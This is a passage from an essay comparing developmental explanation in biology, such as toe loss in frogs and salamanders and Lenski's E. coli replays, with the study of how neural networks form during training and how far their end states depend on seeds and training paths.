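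A researcher who ablated such a circuit and tested the model on familiar strings would detect no effect and might conclude that the circuit does nothing. Li and colleagues found more generally that the harm ablating a head does to performance on familiar strings is only weakly related to the harm on unfamiliar ones. Anyone with the model can test how it treats ")(" by running that string, and a researcher who has seen other models pass through the first-bracket phase has a reason to try it.

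## What development explains

Supporters of developmental explanation expect more from it than hints about which inputs to test. They make three claims, which rest on different evidence:

- Development explains why some forms arise and others do not.
- The process that builds a system has a shorter description than the system itself.
- Watching a system develop reveals parts that are hard to see once it has finished.

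### Which toe goes first

Most frogs and salamanders have five toes on each hind foot, but some species have lost one or more. Frogs first lose digit 1, the counterpart of the human big toe, while salamanders lose digits 5 and 4, on the other side of the foot. In the 1980s Pere Alberch, a biologist then at Harvard, and his collaborator Emily Gale looked to the embryo for an explanation, rather than considering only adaptive reasons why a frog can spare its first toe and a salamander its fifth.

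*The role of timing in the development and evolution of the limb* describes how researchers began by comparing the order in which toes form in frogs and salamanders with the order in which species had lost them. Toes form in a different order in the two groups, but in both, the last toe to form is the first to disappear in evolution.

Alberch and Gale then tried to cause the loss themselves in larvae of the African clawed frog and the axolotl, a salamander. Sánchez Arteaga describes the procedure in *The Logic of Monsters* (2024).

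1. They anaesthetised a larva and pricked the bud of its left hind limb at four points, so that a drug could soak in.
2. They slid a piece of tin foil under the bud to shield the rest of the body.
3. For 25 minutes they covered the bud with filter paper soaked in colchicine, which stops cells from dividing and so leaves the bud with fewer of them.
4. They let the limb grow and compared it with the untreated right foot. They also repeated the steps with a salt solution in place of the drug, to check the effect of the handling alone.

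More than 90 per cent of the animals survived, and about a third lost a whole toe. The frogs lost digit 1 far more often than any other, while the axolotls lost only digit 5. These digits are on opposite sides of the foot, and in each species the same drug had removed toes from the side that evolution had reduced.

Alberch and Gale argue that a bud with too few cells runs out of them before it forms the last toe. Anything that shrinks the bud, such as a mutation that slows cell division or selection for a smaller body, should therefore have the same result. If so, the loss of digit 1 in frogs need not mean that it was their least useful toe.

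Alberch argued that if natural selection alone determined the shape of a foot, the drug should have produced all sorts of deformities, from which selection would later remove the bad ones. But the drug produced only a few kinds. Selection cannot explain this pattern, because there had been no selection among the drugged larvae. He reasoned in the same way about two-headed animals, which turn up in many vertebrate species, while three-headed ones hardly ever do.

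The experiment is good evidence that development makes some variants much more likely than others, but weaker evidence that this bias steered evolution. Alberch and Gale treated only one species from each group. If each had been equally likely to lose toes from either side of the foot, both would have matched the evolutionary pattern one time in four. Selection may also have influenced the order in which toes form. And losing the last toe to form might harm the animal least, in which case selection and development would both favour its loss.

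Frietson Galis and colleagues raised a different objection. They claim that when a species loses a toe, its embryos still begin to build the toe and then destroy the rudiment. In their view, species rarely change the number of toes because mutations that change it also cause harm elsewhere in the body. In *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas*, Nuño de la Rosa and Müller (2024) answer that Galis is explaining why the number of toes is stable, whereas Alberch wanted to explain why frogs and salamanders lose different toes. They add that a rudiment may stop growing for lack of dividing cells, as Alberch's account would predict.

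They are right that these are different questions. But if embryos usually build the toe and then break it down, a shortage of cells in the early bud does not explain its loss, and the match with the colchicine experiment is weaker evidence. Extra toes support Alberch's view. In cats, several mutations keep cells dividing in the region where the last toes form, and the extra toes mostly appear on that side of the paw.

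### Whether development is only a proximate cause

In Mayr's scheme, the growth of a frog's foot is a proximate cause, while the loss of a toe over millions of years needs an ultimate cause. Laland and colleagues challenged this division in 2011 with cases such as the peacock's tail. In *More on how and why*, Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012) clarified that they still find the distinction between "how" and "why" questions useful, but object that it led many biologists to believe that development has no bearing on evolutionary questions. *What's Wrong with Evolutionary Causation?* lists this objection among five current criticisms of the standard view of evolution.

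*Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, a paper on human cooperation, replies that anyone who says that proximate and ultimate causes affect each other has already distinguished them. The two kinds of cause also act in turn, as when peahens' choices of mates alter the selection that acts on later generations. Biologists can therefore treat the choices as a cause of evolution and still leave them out of the ultimate explanation, and the strictest defenders of Mayr say that they should. Svensson (2017), in *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process*, adds that biologists in the standard tradition have long studied such feedback.

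The reply is correct about the logic, but the frog's foot is a problem for the strict version. Why frogs lost digit 1 rather than digit 5 is a question about evolution. Selection for smaller feet does not answer it, because the same selection would make a salamander lose digit 5. If Alberch is right, a complete answer must explain how a limb bud makes toes. Biologists may still call that a proximate cause, but then some ultimate explanations must include proximate causes.

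A similar question arises for networks whenever two solutions fit the training data equally well, as counting brackets and checking their nesting did for the bracket classifiers. Since both solutions lower the loss, the difference between a model that counts and one that checks nesting has to be explained by something else about the training, such as the starting weights or the penalty on large weights.

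### A hundred lines of code

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, the computational neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that a network's development has a shorter description than the trained network. Fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. Students learn to understand the code in an ordinary course, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels that they grasp how the weights distinguish a cat from a dog. They conclude that, for now, we understand such a network best through its architecture, loss and learning rule.

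Lillicrap and Kording use two games to show that a few rules are enough for some tasks but not for others. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has no such short list. People have written instructional books about it for centuries, and whichever few rules a player picks, the ones left out still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect recognising objects to be more like Go, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from any others. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and one in a famous song is red. A system that knows these facts has to store them. When researchers tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, they could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to understand.

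Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following every atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that neuroscientists will find a similar summary of the brain, though some hope to. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of events as far back as the animal's birth. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may eventually find a readable description of a trained network.

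Their short description leaves out the training data. If the computer's arithmetic is repeatable, a training procedure *T* fixes the final weights:

weights = *T*(code, data, seed).

Code, data and seed together are therefore a complete description of the weights, but a long one. AlexNet, the image classifier that made neural networks famous in 2012, has roughly 60 million weights, which take up about 0.24 gigabytes. The ImageNet photographs it learned from take up roughly 140 gigabytes as distributed, nearly six hundred times as much. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether we are "doomed to carry around the full ImageNet dataset" as part of an explanation of vision.

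Lillicrap and Kording divide a neural network into principles, which people can understand, and data, which nobody can communicate in full. They claim only that the principles are short, and they divide the brain the same way. Human DNA holds at most six billion bits (750 megabytes), much of it redundant, so the instructions for building a brain may be simple enough to understand even if what the brain learns is not.

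### One recipe, many networks

Suppose two networks come from the same hundred lines of code. One learns from photographs in which every cow stands in a meadow, and it fails to recognise a cow on a beach. The other learns from photographs of cows in many different places, and it recognises the cow on the beach. The shared code cannot explain this difference, but it can explain what the networks have in common. For instance, both can recognise a cow in any corner of a photograph, largely because their design applies the same detectors everywhere in the picture. The random starting weights and the data explain the rest, and Lillicrap and Kording set the data aside.

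Adding the data to the recipe does not always help. The recipe for the network that adds on a clock face fits on a page, data included, because a single rule generates every example. Yet it does not include the sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues found in the finished weights, and their description of what the weights do is about as short as the recipe. Lillicrap and Kording say that we should be able to model the finished system where the world is simple, such as the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when the head turns. But then whether a short description exists depends on the task, not on whether we study the process or the product.

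Lillicrap and Kording also argue that the recipe is more useful than the weights to anyone who wants to change a network. This is true for building a different network, but a researcher who wants to know why a model answered "Austin" learns more by switching off its Texas features than by rereading the training code.

### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues want a theory of training, and would not accept a recipe alone as one. They complain that developers "fix it in post", a film-making phrase for leaving a mistake to be corrected in editing. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men in response to prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but did not change the model. Biderman and colleagues grant that it is useful to know why a model gave a particular output, but they think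 scientists should also ask why the model developed the behaviour.

They propose three abilities as signs of progress, each harder than the one before.

*Predicting* means forecasting a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins. Developers can already estimate the loss from the model's size and the amount of computation used in training. They are much worse at predicting which passages a model will memorise word for word. Partly trained copies of the model predict this better than fully trained smaller models do, so the course of training contains useful information, but the forecasts are still not good enough.

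*Intervening* means noticing that a run is going wrong and correcting it, for example by rebalancing the data when a bias starts to appear.

*Designing* means choosing a property in advance and finding a procedure that reliably produces it. Suppose developers want an image generator's pictures of each occupation to show the same share of women as United States labour statistics. Training it on pictures with those proportions does not achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

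They do not treat these abilities as the goal, because they object to recipes that work for unknown reasons. A developer could predict by fitting a curve to earlier runs, or find a successful procedure by trying thousands, without understanding why either method worked.

Biderman and colleagues answer four opposing views. Some engineers say that trial and error works well enough. Biderman and colleagues reply that it gives little warning of failures, and that success with a model of one size is a poor guide to the next. Others think networks are too complicated or too random for theory. The reply is that loss can already be predicted, and that thermodynamics and genetics deal successfully with random processes. A third group expects AI systems to take over the research, so that people need not understand the results. Biderman and colleagues fear that this would only produce models faster,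 with failures that nobody can explain. Some safety researchers say that harm has to be reduced now, with whatever methods are available. Biderman and colleagues agree that quick fixes are often necessary, but blame the habit of fixing models after training for recurring failures such as *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to break its own rules. That claim is hard to assess until someone designs a training procedure that prevents jailbreaks.

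They do not answer the physiologist's objection that a good account of the finished network already explains how it works. Their opening example even supports this objection. We can predict a tennis ball's flight from its present position, velocity and acceleration, without knowing who threw it. Training is similar, because each step depends on the current weights, the next sample of data and any running totals the procedure keeps. A theory of training would describe how one state leads to the next. It would explain why a network has an induction head and whether another network is likely to have one, but we would still have to examine the head to find out how it works.

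### An embryo drawn from text

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, defines developmental interpretability as the study of how mechanisms form, change and settle during training. He expects this study to reveal which circuits a surviving circuit competed with and replaced, and those replaced circuits are hard to find in a finished model. He also compares analyzing a finished model to an autopsy, which finds the cause of death too late, but this is unfair because developers can examine a finished model before anyone uses it.

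*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) offers the most literal version of the analogy. Embryologists measure the activity of many genes in each cell, then map the cells so that those with similar activity lie close together. Wang and colleagues replaced cells with tokens in their contexts, and gene activity with *susceptibility*, which measures how a given attention head affects the prediction of a given token.

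To measure it, they make many small random changes to the head's weights, favouring changes that keep the average loss low. For each change they record Δ, the rise in the average loss *L*, and also how far the loss *ℓ* on the chosen token exceeds that average. The susceptibility *χ* is minus the covariance of the two:

*χ* = −Cov(Δ, *ℓ* − *L*).

Suppose three equally likely changes to the head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the loss on "Ortega" then exceeds the average by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The two sets of numbers rise together, with a covariance of 0.02, so *χ* is −0.02. Damage to this head worsens the prediction of "Ortega" more than predictions in general, which suggests that the head helps the model predict "Ortega". If the excess had instead fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, *χ* would be +0.02, and the head would probably be hindering that prediction.

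Wang and colleagues studied a tiny model with three million weights, two layers of eight attention heads, and no multi-layer perceptrons. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each attention head. They calculated these for 260,000 tokens and plotted the results with UMAP, which places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. The plot looks like a long, thin animal, which they named the "rainbow serpent". A token's position along its length mostly reflects whether the heads in general support the token or suppress it. They repeated the plot for checkpoints at the ends of four periods of training.

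| Training steps | What the model acquires | What happens in the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Common pairs of tokens | The body is thin and the kinds of token are mixed |
| 900 to 9,000 | Longer patterns, then heads that mark each token with the one before it | Beginnings and ends of words drift apart, and some spaces leave the body |
| 9,000 to 17,500 | Induction heads | The body thickens, with repeated phrases along its belly, and the spaces rejoin it |
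| 17,500 to 50,000 | Main changes not identified | The spaces join the body at a second point |

The thickening can be used to check the method because earlier studies had established when this model's induction circuit forms. Wang and colleagues trained three more copies of the model with different seeds. Different heads perform induction in each copy, but the four drawings have much the same layout.

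The term "body plan" can mislead, because the points in the serpent are pieces of text given to the model, whereas the cells in a map of an embryo are parts of the embryo. The drawing shows which pieces of text the model's heads treat alike. A bulge is a sign that some mechanism distinguishes the pieces in it from the rest, but that mechanism still has to be found.

### What the earlier checkpoints added

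One such bulge, which Wang and colleagues called the "spacing fin", was new to them. It is a group of spaces and line breaks that sticks out from the serpent's lower back. The tokens in it all follow other spaces, as happens in indented computer code. Tokens farther out tend to have more spaces before them, and some at the edge follow hundreds. This suggests that the model counts the spaces in some way. Wang and colleagues do not know how it does so, and they expect the fin to depend on the vocabulary they used, which often treats a single space as its own token.

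The fin is the researchers' best evidence that the method can reveal something unknown, but it is not good evidence that they needed to watch the model develop. The fin is plainly visible in the drawing of the finished model, and the measurements relating it to the number of preceding spaces also come from the end of training. Susceptibility itself measures the model's present state and requires only one set of weights and some text to test them on.

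The series of drawings also attracted attention, because the movement of the spaces was the most obvious large change after the induction circuit. It showed that a cluster of spaces separated from the body and later rejoined it, which nobody could have learned from the final drawing. The separation does not seem to matter much to the result, since it occurred with two of the four seeds and the fin formed with all four.

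The plotting method mattered more than the checkpoints. When Wang and colleagues plotted the same final data along the three directions of greatest variation, the fin could no longer be distinguished from the other points. Those directions account for 98.4 per cent of the variation, so whatever sets the fin apart lies in the remaining 1.6 per cent. A fair test of the developmental claim would give one team only the final plots of some new models and another team the whole series, then compare which real structures each team finds.

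### Features that replace one another

A three-million-weight model may not be typical. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied two models from the Pythia family. The larger has 6.9 billion weights, about 2,300 times as many as the model with the fin. Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints of each model. Ge and colleagues took 32 of these and looked for features they could follow from one to the next.

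Their tool is a *crosscoder*. It describes the activations *a* at checkpoint *t*, for an input *x*, as a sum of features:

*a*ₜ(*x*) ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ,ₜ + *b*ₜ.

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly the input activates feature *i*, *d*ᵢ,ₜ is the vector that represents this feature at checkpoint *t*, and *b*ₜ is a constant. Training the crosscoder shrinks *d*ᵢ,ₜ towards zero at any checkpoint where the feature is not useful, so the length of *d*ᵢ,ₜ shows when the feature appears and how strong it becomes.

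Most features began to form around training step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the model was mainly learning how often each token occurs and how often one follows another, which is enough to bring the loss down quickly. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly came between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the way an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. In a sample of 100 features that another language model rated for complexity, the correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

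Some features that respond to particular tokens exist before training begins, when the network's weights are still random. The first checkpoint therefore helps identify features that are not evidence of learning. Biderman and colleagues make the same point about methods, since some popular tools for interpreting networks give plausible results even on untrained ones. Researchers who no longer have the first checkpoint can test these tools on any newly randomised network of the same design.

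Ge and colleagues also found a case of the replacement Kendiukhov would hope to see. To complete "The teachers near the desk", the smaller model has to ignore "desk" and choose "are" to agree with "teachers". One of its features marks phrases like "near the desk", and two others mark where such phrases end. Each of the three contributed most to the right answer at a different time in training. A study of the final model would show which features matter at the end, but not that others had contributed more earlier.

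It is somewhat unclear how to read this, because *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the same at every checkpoint. The crosscoder therefore lets a feature change its strength and direction but not the inputs it responds to. If one feature gradually became more precise, the crosscoder would have to represent it as several features that replace each other over time. One of the two features that mark the end of a phrase is more accurate than the other, as we would expect in that case. Ge and colleagues could test this by training a separate dictionary of features at each checkpoint and comparing what the features respond to.

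### Flies that grew up differently

Lillicrap and Kording end by advising neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Few have taken a developmental approach, at least among those who model neural circuits. The Transmitter's *Computational and systems neuroscience needs development* reports that over ten years, roughly 2 per cent of the talks and abstracts at COSYNE, that field's main conference, dealt with development, and most of those abstracts were about changes after birth. The count measures interest in development, but it does not show that the other 98 per cent missed an explanation they needed. Hodgkin and Huxley, for example, ignored the growth of the squid's axon without missing an explanation they needed.

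The Transmitter's better argument is an experiment on the mushroom body, a region of the fly's brain where signals about odours spread from a small number of cells to a much larger number. Theorists had long had ideas about what such an "expansion layer" is good for, but these were hard to test because nobody can easily add cells to an adult brain. Maria Ahmed, Josie Clowney and colleagues altered the flies' genes so that the region developed with different wiring. Changing the density of the connections altered how selectively single cells responded to odours. Changing the number of cells altered how well the flies learned to tell odours apart, and some flies learned better than normal ones.

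The researchers wanted to know what the number of cells and the density of connections contribute to the adult fly's behaviour, and they altered development to produce the animals they needed. Leavitt and Morcos used training in the same way when they penalised selective neurons, as did Chen and colleagues when they suppressed syntactic attention. A drawback of this method, which ablation avoids, is that a fly with extra cells can adjust to them throughout its development. The experimenters therefore have to check what else is different about its brain before they attribute its behaviour to the extra cells.

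## How far the end state depends on the route

*Path dependence* is the degree to which a trained network's end state depends on the route taken during training, and not only on the task, the data and the architecture (the network's basic design). Changing how a fly develops can change the adult, but many such changes make no difference to it. Similarly, a marble released anywhere on the side of a round bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but if the bowl has two hollows, the one it ends in depends on where it started.

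Researchers can ask whether the route affects the result, and whether they can infer the route from the result. If they can infer it, the route must have affected the result, because otherwise it would have left no trace. But even when the route affects the result, they may be unable to recover most of it. For example, a marble in the left-hand hollow must have started on the left, but its final position doesn't show where on that side it started.

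Biologists also distinguish two ways history can affect an outcome. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* separates cases where the outcome depends on the preceding state from cases where the same state leads to different outcomes. In a neural network, the preceding state is the starting weights, and the order of the data is a chance event that can lead the same starting weights to different end states. A new seed usually changes both the starting weights and the data order, so comparing seeds does not show which one caused the difference.

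### Two weights and a number that never changes

A network with two weights is simple enough to answer both questions exactly. It multiplies its input by one weight and then by the other:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₂*w*₁*x*.

Suppose the task is to double the input, and the only training example is *x* = 1. Any two weights with a product of 2 do this perfectly, such as 1 and 2, or 4 and ½. With *e* = *w*₁*w*₂ − 2 for the error, let the loss be *L* = ½*e*². Under gradient flow, with its infinitely small steps, the weights change at these rates:

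d*w*₁/d*t* = −*e w*₂ and d*w*₂/d*t* = −*e w*₁.

Now take the difference between the squares of the weights, *D* = *w*₂² − *w*₁². By the chain rule,

d*D*/d*t* = 2*w*₂(d*w*₂/d*t*) − 2*w*₁(d*w*₁/d*t*) = −2*e w*₁*w*₂ + 2*e w*₁*w*₂ = 0.

*D* therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. If the weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) start at (0.1, 0.5), *D* is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. If they start at (0.5, 0.7), it is 0.49 − 0.25, which is also 0.24. When training ends, the product is 2, so *w*₂ = 2/*w*₁ and

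4/*w*₁² − *w*₁² = 0.24.

If *u* = *w*₁², then *u*² + 0.24*u* − 4 = 0, whose positive solution is about 1.884. Both runs therefore end at about (1.372, 1.457). The first run passes through the second one's starting point, because *w*₂ must be 0.7 when *w*₁ reaches 0.5. A run that starts at (0.1, 1.5) has a *D* of 2.24 and ends at about (1.083, 1.847).

The starting point changes the final weights, but all three networks still double their input. The final weights alone are enough to calculate *D*, but not to work out where on the curve the run began.

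Training also preserves the sign of the sum of the weights, because the two weights' rates of change add up to −*e*(*w*₁ + *w*₂). A run from (−0.1, −0.5) also has a *D* of 0.24, but it ends at (−1.372, −1.457). That network doubles its input too, because the two minus signs cancel.

Many training procedures include *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. Adding (*λ*/2)(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) to the loss adds −*λw*₁ to the first rate and −*λw*₂ to the second. The terms with *e* cancel as before, which leaves

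d*D*/d*t* = −2*λw*₂² + 2*λw*₁² = −2*λD*, and so *D*(*t*) = *D*(0) exp(−2*λt*).

With *λ* = 0.01, *D* falls from 0.24 to about 0.03 after 100 units of time and is practically zero after 1,000. Both weights approach 1.411, and their product is 1.99 because the penalty holds it slightly below 2. Only the sign of the start can still be recovered from the weights. Ordinary training with finite steps also reduces *D* slightly, since a step of size *η* multiplies it by 1 − *η*²*e*². With *η* = 0.1, a run from (0.1, 0.5) loses about 4 per cent of *D* at the first step and stops losing it once the error is zero.

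### Replaying evolution from the freezer

To test the path dependence of evolution, Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life, erasing what happened, and letting it run again. He expected any replay to lead "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*). Nobody can replay the history of life, but microbiologists can replay the evolution of bacteria, because many bacteria survive freezing.

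In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. Every day, researchers move one per cent of each population into fresh broth, where it grows for about 6.6 generations. The broth contains a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. All 12 populations evolved to grow faster in this broth, and their cells became larger. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to use the citrate. After 30 years, it was still the only one that had done so (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

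The ability to use citrate may have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria with certain earlier mutations. In 2008 Zachary Blount and colleagues tested these explanations by reviving bacteria from different points in the population's past and letting them evolve again. If the cause was a single rare mutation, bacteria from every period should have been equally likely to evolve the ability. The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples evolved the ability significantly more often, and the researchers concluded that a mutation that made it more likely had arisen by generation 20,000.

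This result fits a general account of why evolution depends on its path, which is that some mutations help only when others are present. According to *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, later changes would not depend on earlier ones if every mutation had the same effect on fitness regardless of which others were present.

In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew ordinary *E. coli* on citrate with little or no other food, and repeatedly obtained bacteria that could use it, some within a dozen generations. The replays therefore do not show that *E. coli* needs 20,000 generations of preparation to use citrate. The long wait depended on Lenski's daily routine, in which glucose was always available and a slight ability to use citrate gave little advantage. Similarly, in the two-weight network, the penalty on large weights determines how much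 of the starting point remains in the final weights.

Researchers also used the frozen samples to learn the order in which mutations arose. A genome from the end of the experiment contains the accumulated mutations but does not show their order. Neural network researchers similarly use checkpoints to learn the order in which changes arose during training.

A network's training is easier to replay than an organism's development, because a researcher can copy a run at any moment, change one copy slightly and let both continue. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) reports that extremely small changes reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge if they are made during an initial "chaotic" phase, and that this effect fades quickly as training continues. Chance therefore has much of its influence on the final network early in training.

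### One rhythm from many different circuits

Lenski's populations differed in an observable trait. In other cases, the route may change a system's parts but not its behaviour. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that the earlier history of viruses affected which genetic changes they acquired but not the resulting traits.

The nerve cells that control a crab's or lobster's stomach are a well-known example of how different components can produce the same behaviour. Three groups of cells fire in a repeating sequence to move food through the pylorus, a part of the stomach. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and the conductances of the cells, the same kind of quantity that Hodgkin and Huxley measured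 in the squid. Very different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. A later modelling study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, selected circuits whose cells all fired in the same order with similar timing. Seven of the circuits' 15 parameters still varied over more than 94 per cent of the range the researchers allowed.

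Real animals vary too. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the important quantities differ two- to sixfold between animals, and suggests that each animal has found its own solution. The simulations do not show how an animal reaches its solution, because Prinz, Bucher and Marder chose the circuits' settings in advance. Their result is compatible with path dependence but does not prove it, since an animal might keep adjusting its conductances throughout life until they no longer depend on their starting values.

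*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains why we should expect such hidden differences. A circuit has many more parameters than its rhythm has features, so many different parameter settings must produce the same rhythm, just as many pairs of weights have the same product. Marder reports that all the crabs coped well with large changes in temperature, acidity and potassium, but that changes extreme enough to make the rhythm collapse revealed how the animals differed.

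### Fine-tuning runs that end in different basins

Two neural networks can also perform alike on ordinary inputs but differ on unusual ones. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined 100 copies of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words. Other researchers had *fine-tuned* the copies, or trained them further, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. The copies all started from the same BERT and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

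Juneja and colleagues compared the copies by blending their weights. For two networks with weights *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ, they computed the loss of the blends

*αθ*ₐ + (1 − *α*)*θ*ᵦ

as *α* went from 0 to 1. If some blend has a much higher loss than the two networks it came from, there is a *barrier* between them. The two-weight network has one. The solutions (1.372, 1.457) and (−1.372, −1.457) both have a loss of zero, but halfway between them lies (0, 0), which answers every input with zero and has a loss of 2. Networks with no barrier between them share a *basin*, like marbles in the same hollow.

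The 100 copies fell into two basins, one with 88 copies and the other with 12. On ordinary sentence pairs, the larger group averaged 84.4 per cent accuracy and the smaller group 83.9 per cent. Juneja and colleagues then tested them on pairs in which both sentences contain the same words but the second does not follow from the first. The larger group was right about 30 per cent of the time and the smaller group less than 10 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the shared words misled both groups, and they misled the smaller group almost every time. The larger group seems to use a different shortcut that takes some account of grammar.

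The sentence pairs are stronger evidence than the barrier that the copies behave differently, because they test behaviour directly. The two doubling networks have a barrier between them but behave identically. Two networks can also have a barrier between them just because they contain the same neurons in a different order, though Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering that would line the copies up better and found none.

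The smaller group might still have contained only slower runs, a worry that Saphra, one of the researchers, described in The Gradient. But across 100 models at three points during fine-tuning, those near the centre of either group became more firmly attached to that group, which is evidence against this explanation.

The team ran this check on a different task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, where the basins hardly differ in behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups scored 0.436 and 0.424 on questions with rearranged words, and 0.879 and 0.872 on ordinary questions. The evidence that runs get trapped therefore comes from a task where being trapped matters little. The runs also made only three passes through the data, so much longer training might free some of them.

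Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among copies of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and longer initial training. The barriers between copies of BERT also shrank greatly when training began with only the final layer. As with the bacteria, changing the procedure made the outcome depend less on chance.

### Near a threshold, the seed decides

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that a gradual change in the chance that a training run succeeds can produce these jumps. Suppose a successful run scores 90 on some test and a failed run scores 0. If the chance of success rises from 40 to 60 per cent between two sizes of model, the average score rises from 36 to 54, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see a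 sudden jump, no change or a decline, depending on the random seeds.

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from 200 random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained when they replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one based on the loss. The route mattered at sizes where some runs succeeded and others failed, but it made no difference for one-layer models, which always failed regardless of width.

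In another experiment, 80 models of each kind learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules fit the training examples, but they give different results for a sentence like "The unicorn that can sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces the nonsensical "Can the unicorn that sing does move?" With one mixture of training data, most six-layer models followed the main-clause rule every time, and some never did. Three-layer models followed neither rule consistently, so their scores on the main-clause rule clustered around 70 per cent.

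Zhao and colleagues also tested models closer to practical size. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a finished model with half a billion weights, and 80 times gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights and trained it again. When a tenth of the new data came from a multiple-choice exam, some models scored almost zero on the exam and the rest scored 25 per cent or more. Guessing among four answers gives 25 per cent, so the gap mostly separates models that learned to answer in the required format from those that did not. When the exam made up more than a fifth of the data, all 80 learned the format. The copies shared everything below the last layer, so this experiment cannot show how much 80 complete training runs would differ.

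### Ten copies of a language model

Training a language model many times from scratch is expensive, but researchers have done it for fairly small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs for each of five models in the Pythia family, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of ten per size. Each run has its own starting weights and its own order of documents.

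Accuracy was generally similar across the ten runs. The exceptions were two runs of the largest model, which also had sudden spikes in their loss. But models with the same accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's *κ*, which corrects for chance:

*κ* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *p* is the share of questions on which two models agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. It peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If all four answers to a multiple-choice question are equally common, *c* is 0.25 and a *κ* of 0.5 means that the models agree on 62.5 per cent of the questions. A table of accuracies would not reveal that they differ on the other 37.5 per cent.

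*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that five of the ten runs at each size gave to every possible next token. The runs did not become steadily more alike as they improved.

| Training steps | What the models are learning | Predictions of the different runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Very little | Similar, because every token gets nearly the same probability |
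| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Quickly become more alike |
| 256 to 2,000 | To use the preceding text | Quickly become less alike |
| After 2,000 | To use longer context, as induction heads form | Slowly become more alike in larger models |

The loss kept falling while the runs' predictions diverged. For example, suppose the correct next token should get a probability of 0.9. Two models that have learned only how common the token is might both give it 0.1. If one later gives it 0.7 and the other 0.3, both predictions have improved, but they now differ.

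The runs of the smallest models never came back together, and ended about as far apart as they began. Across the models, predictions agreed most for frequent tokens and for words like "the" and "of". For rare tokens, the runs ended further apart than they started. A common word appears in so many training examples that almost any route leads to the same prediction, but training includes only a few examples of a rare word, so the starting weights and data order have more influence.

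Some internal events vary as little between runs as accuracy does. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token emerged at roughly the same point in each run of the smallest model. Wang and colleagues also found that their four drawings of a tiny model looked much alike, but they did not investigate the smaller differences. They acknowledged some tension between wanting all seeds to look alike and wanting a method that can detect real differences between seeds.

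### The same lessons in a different order

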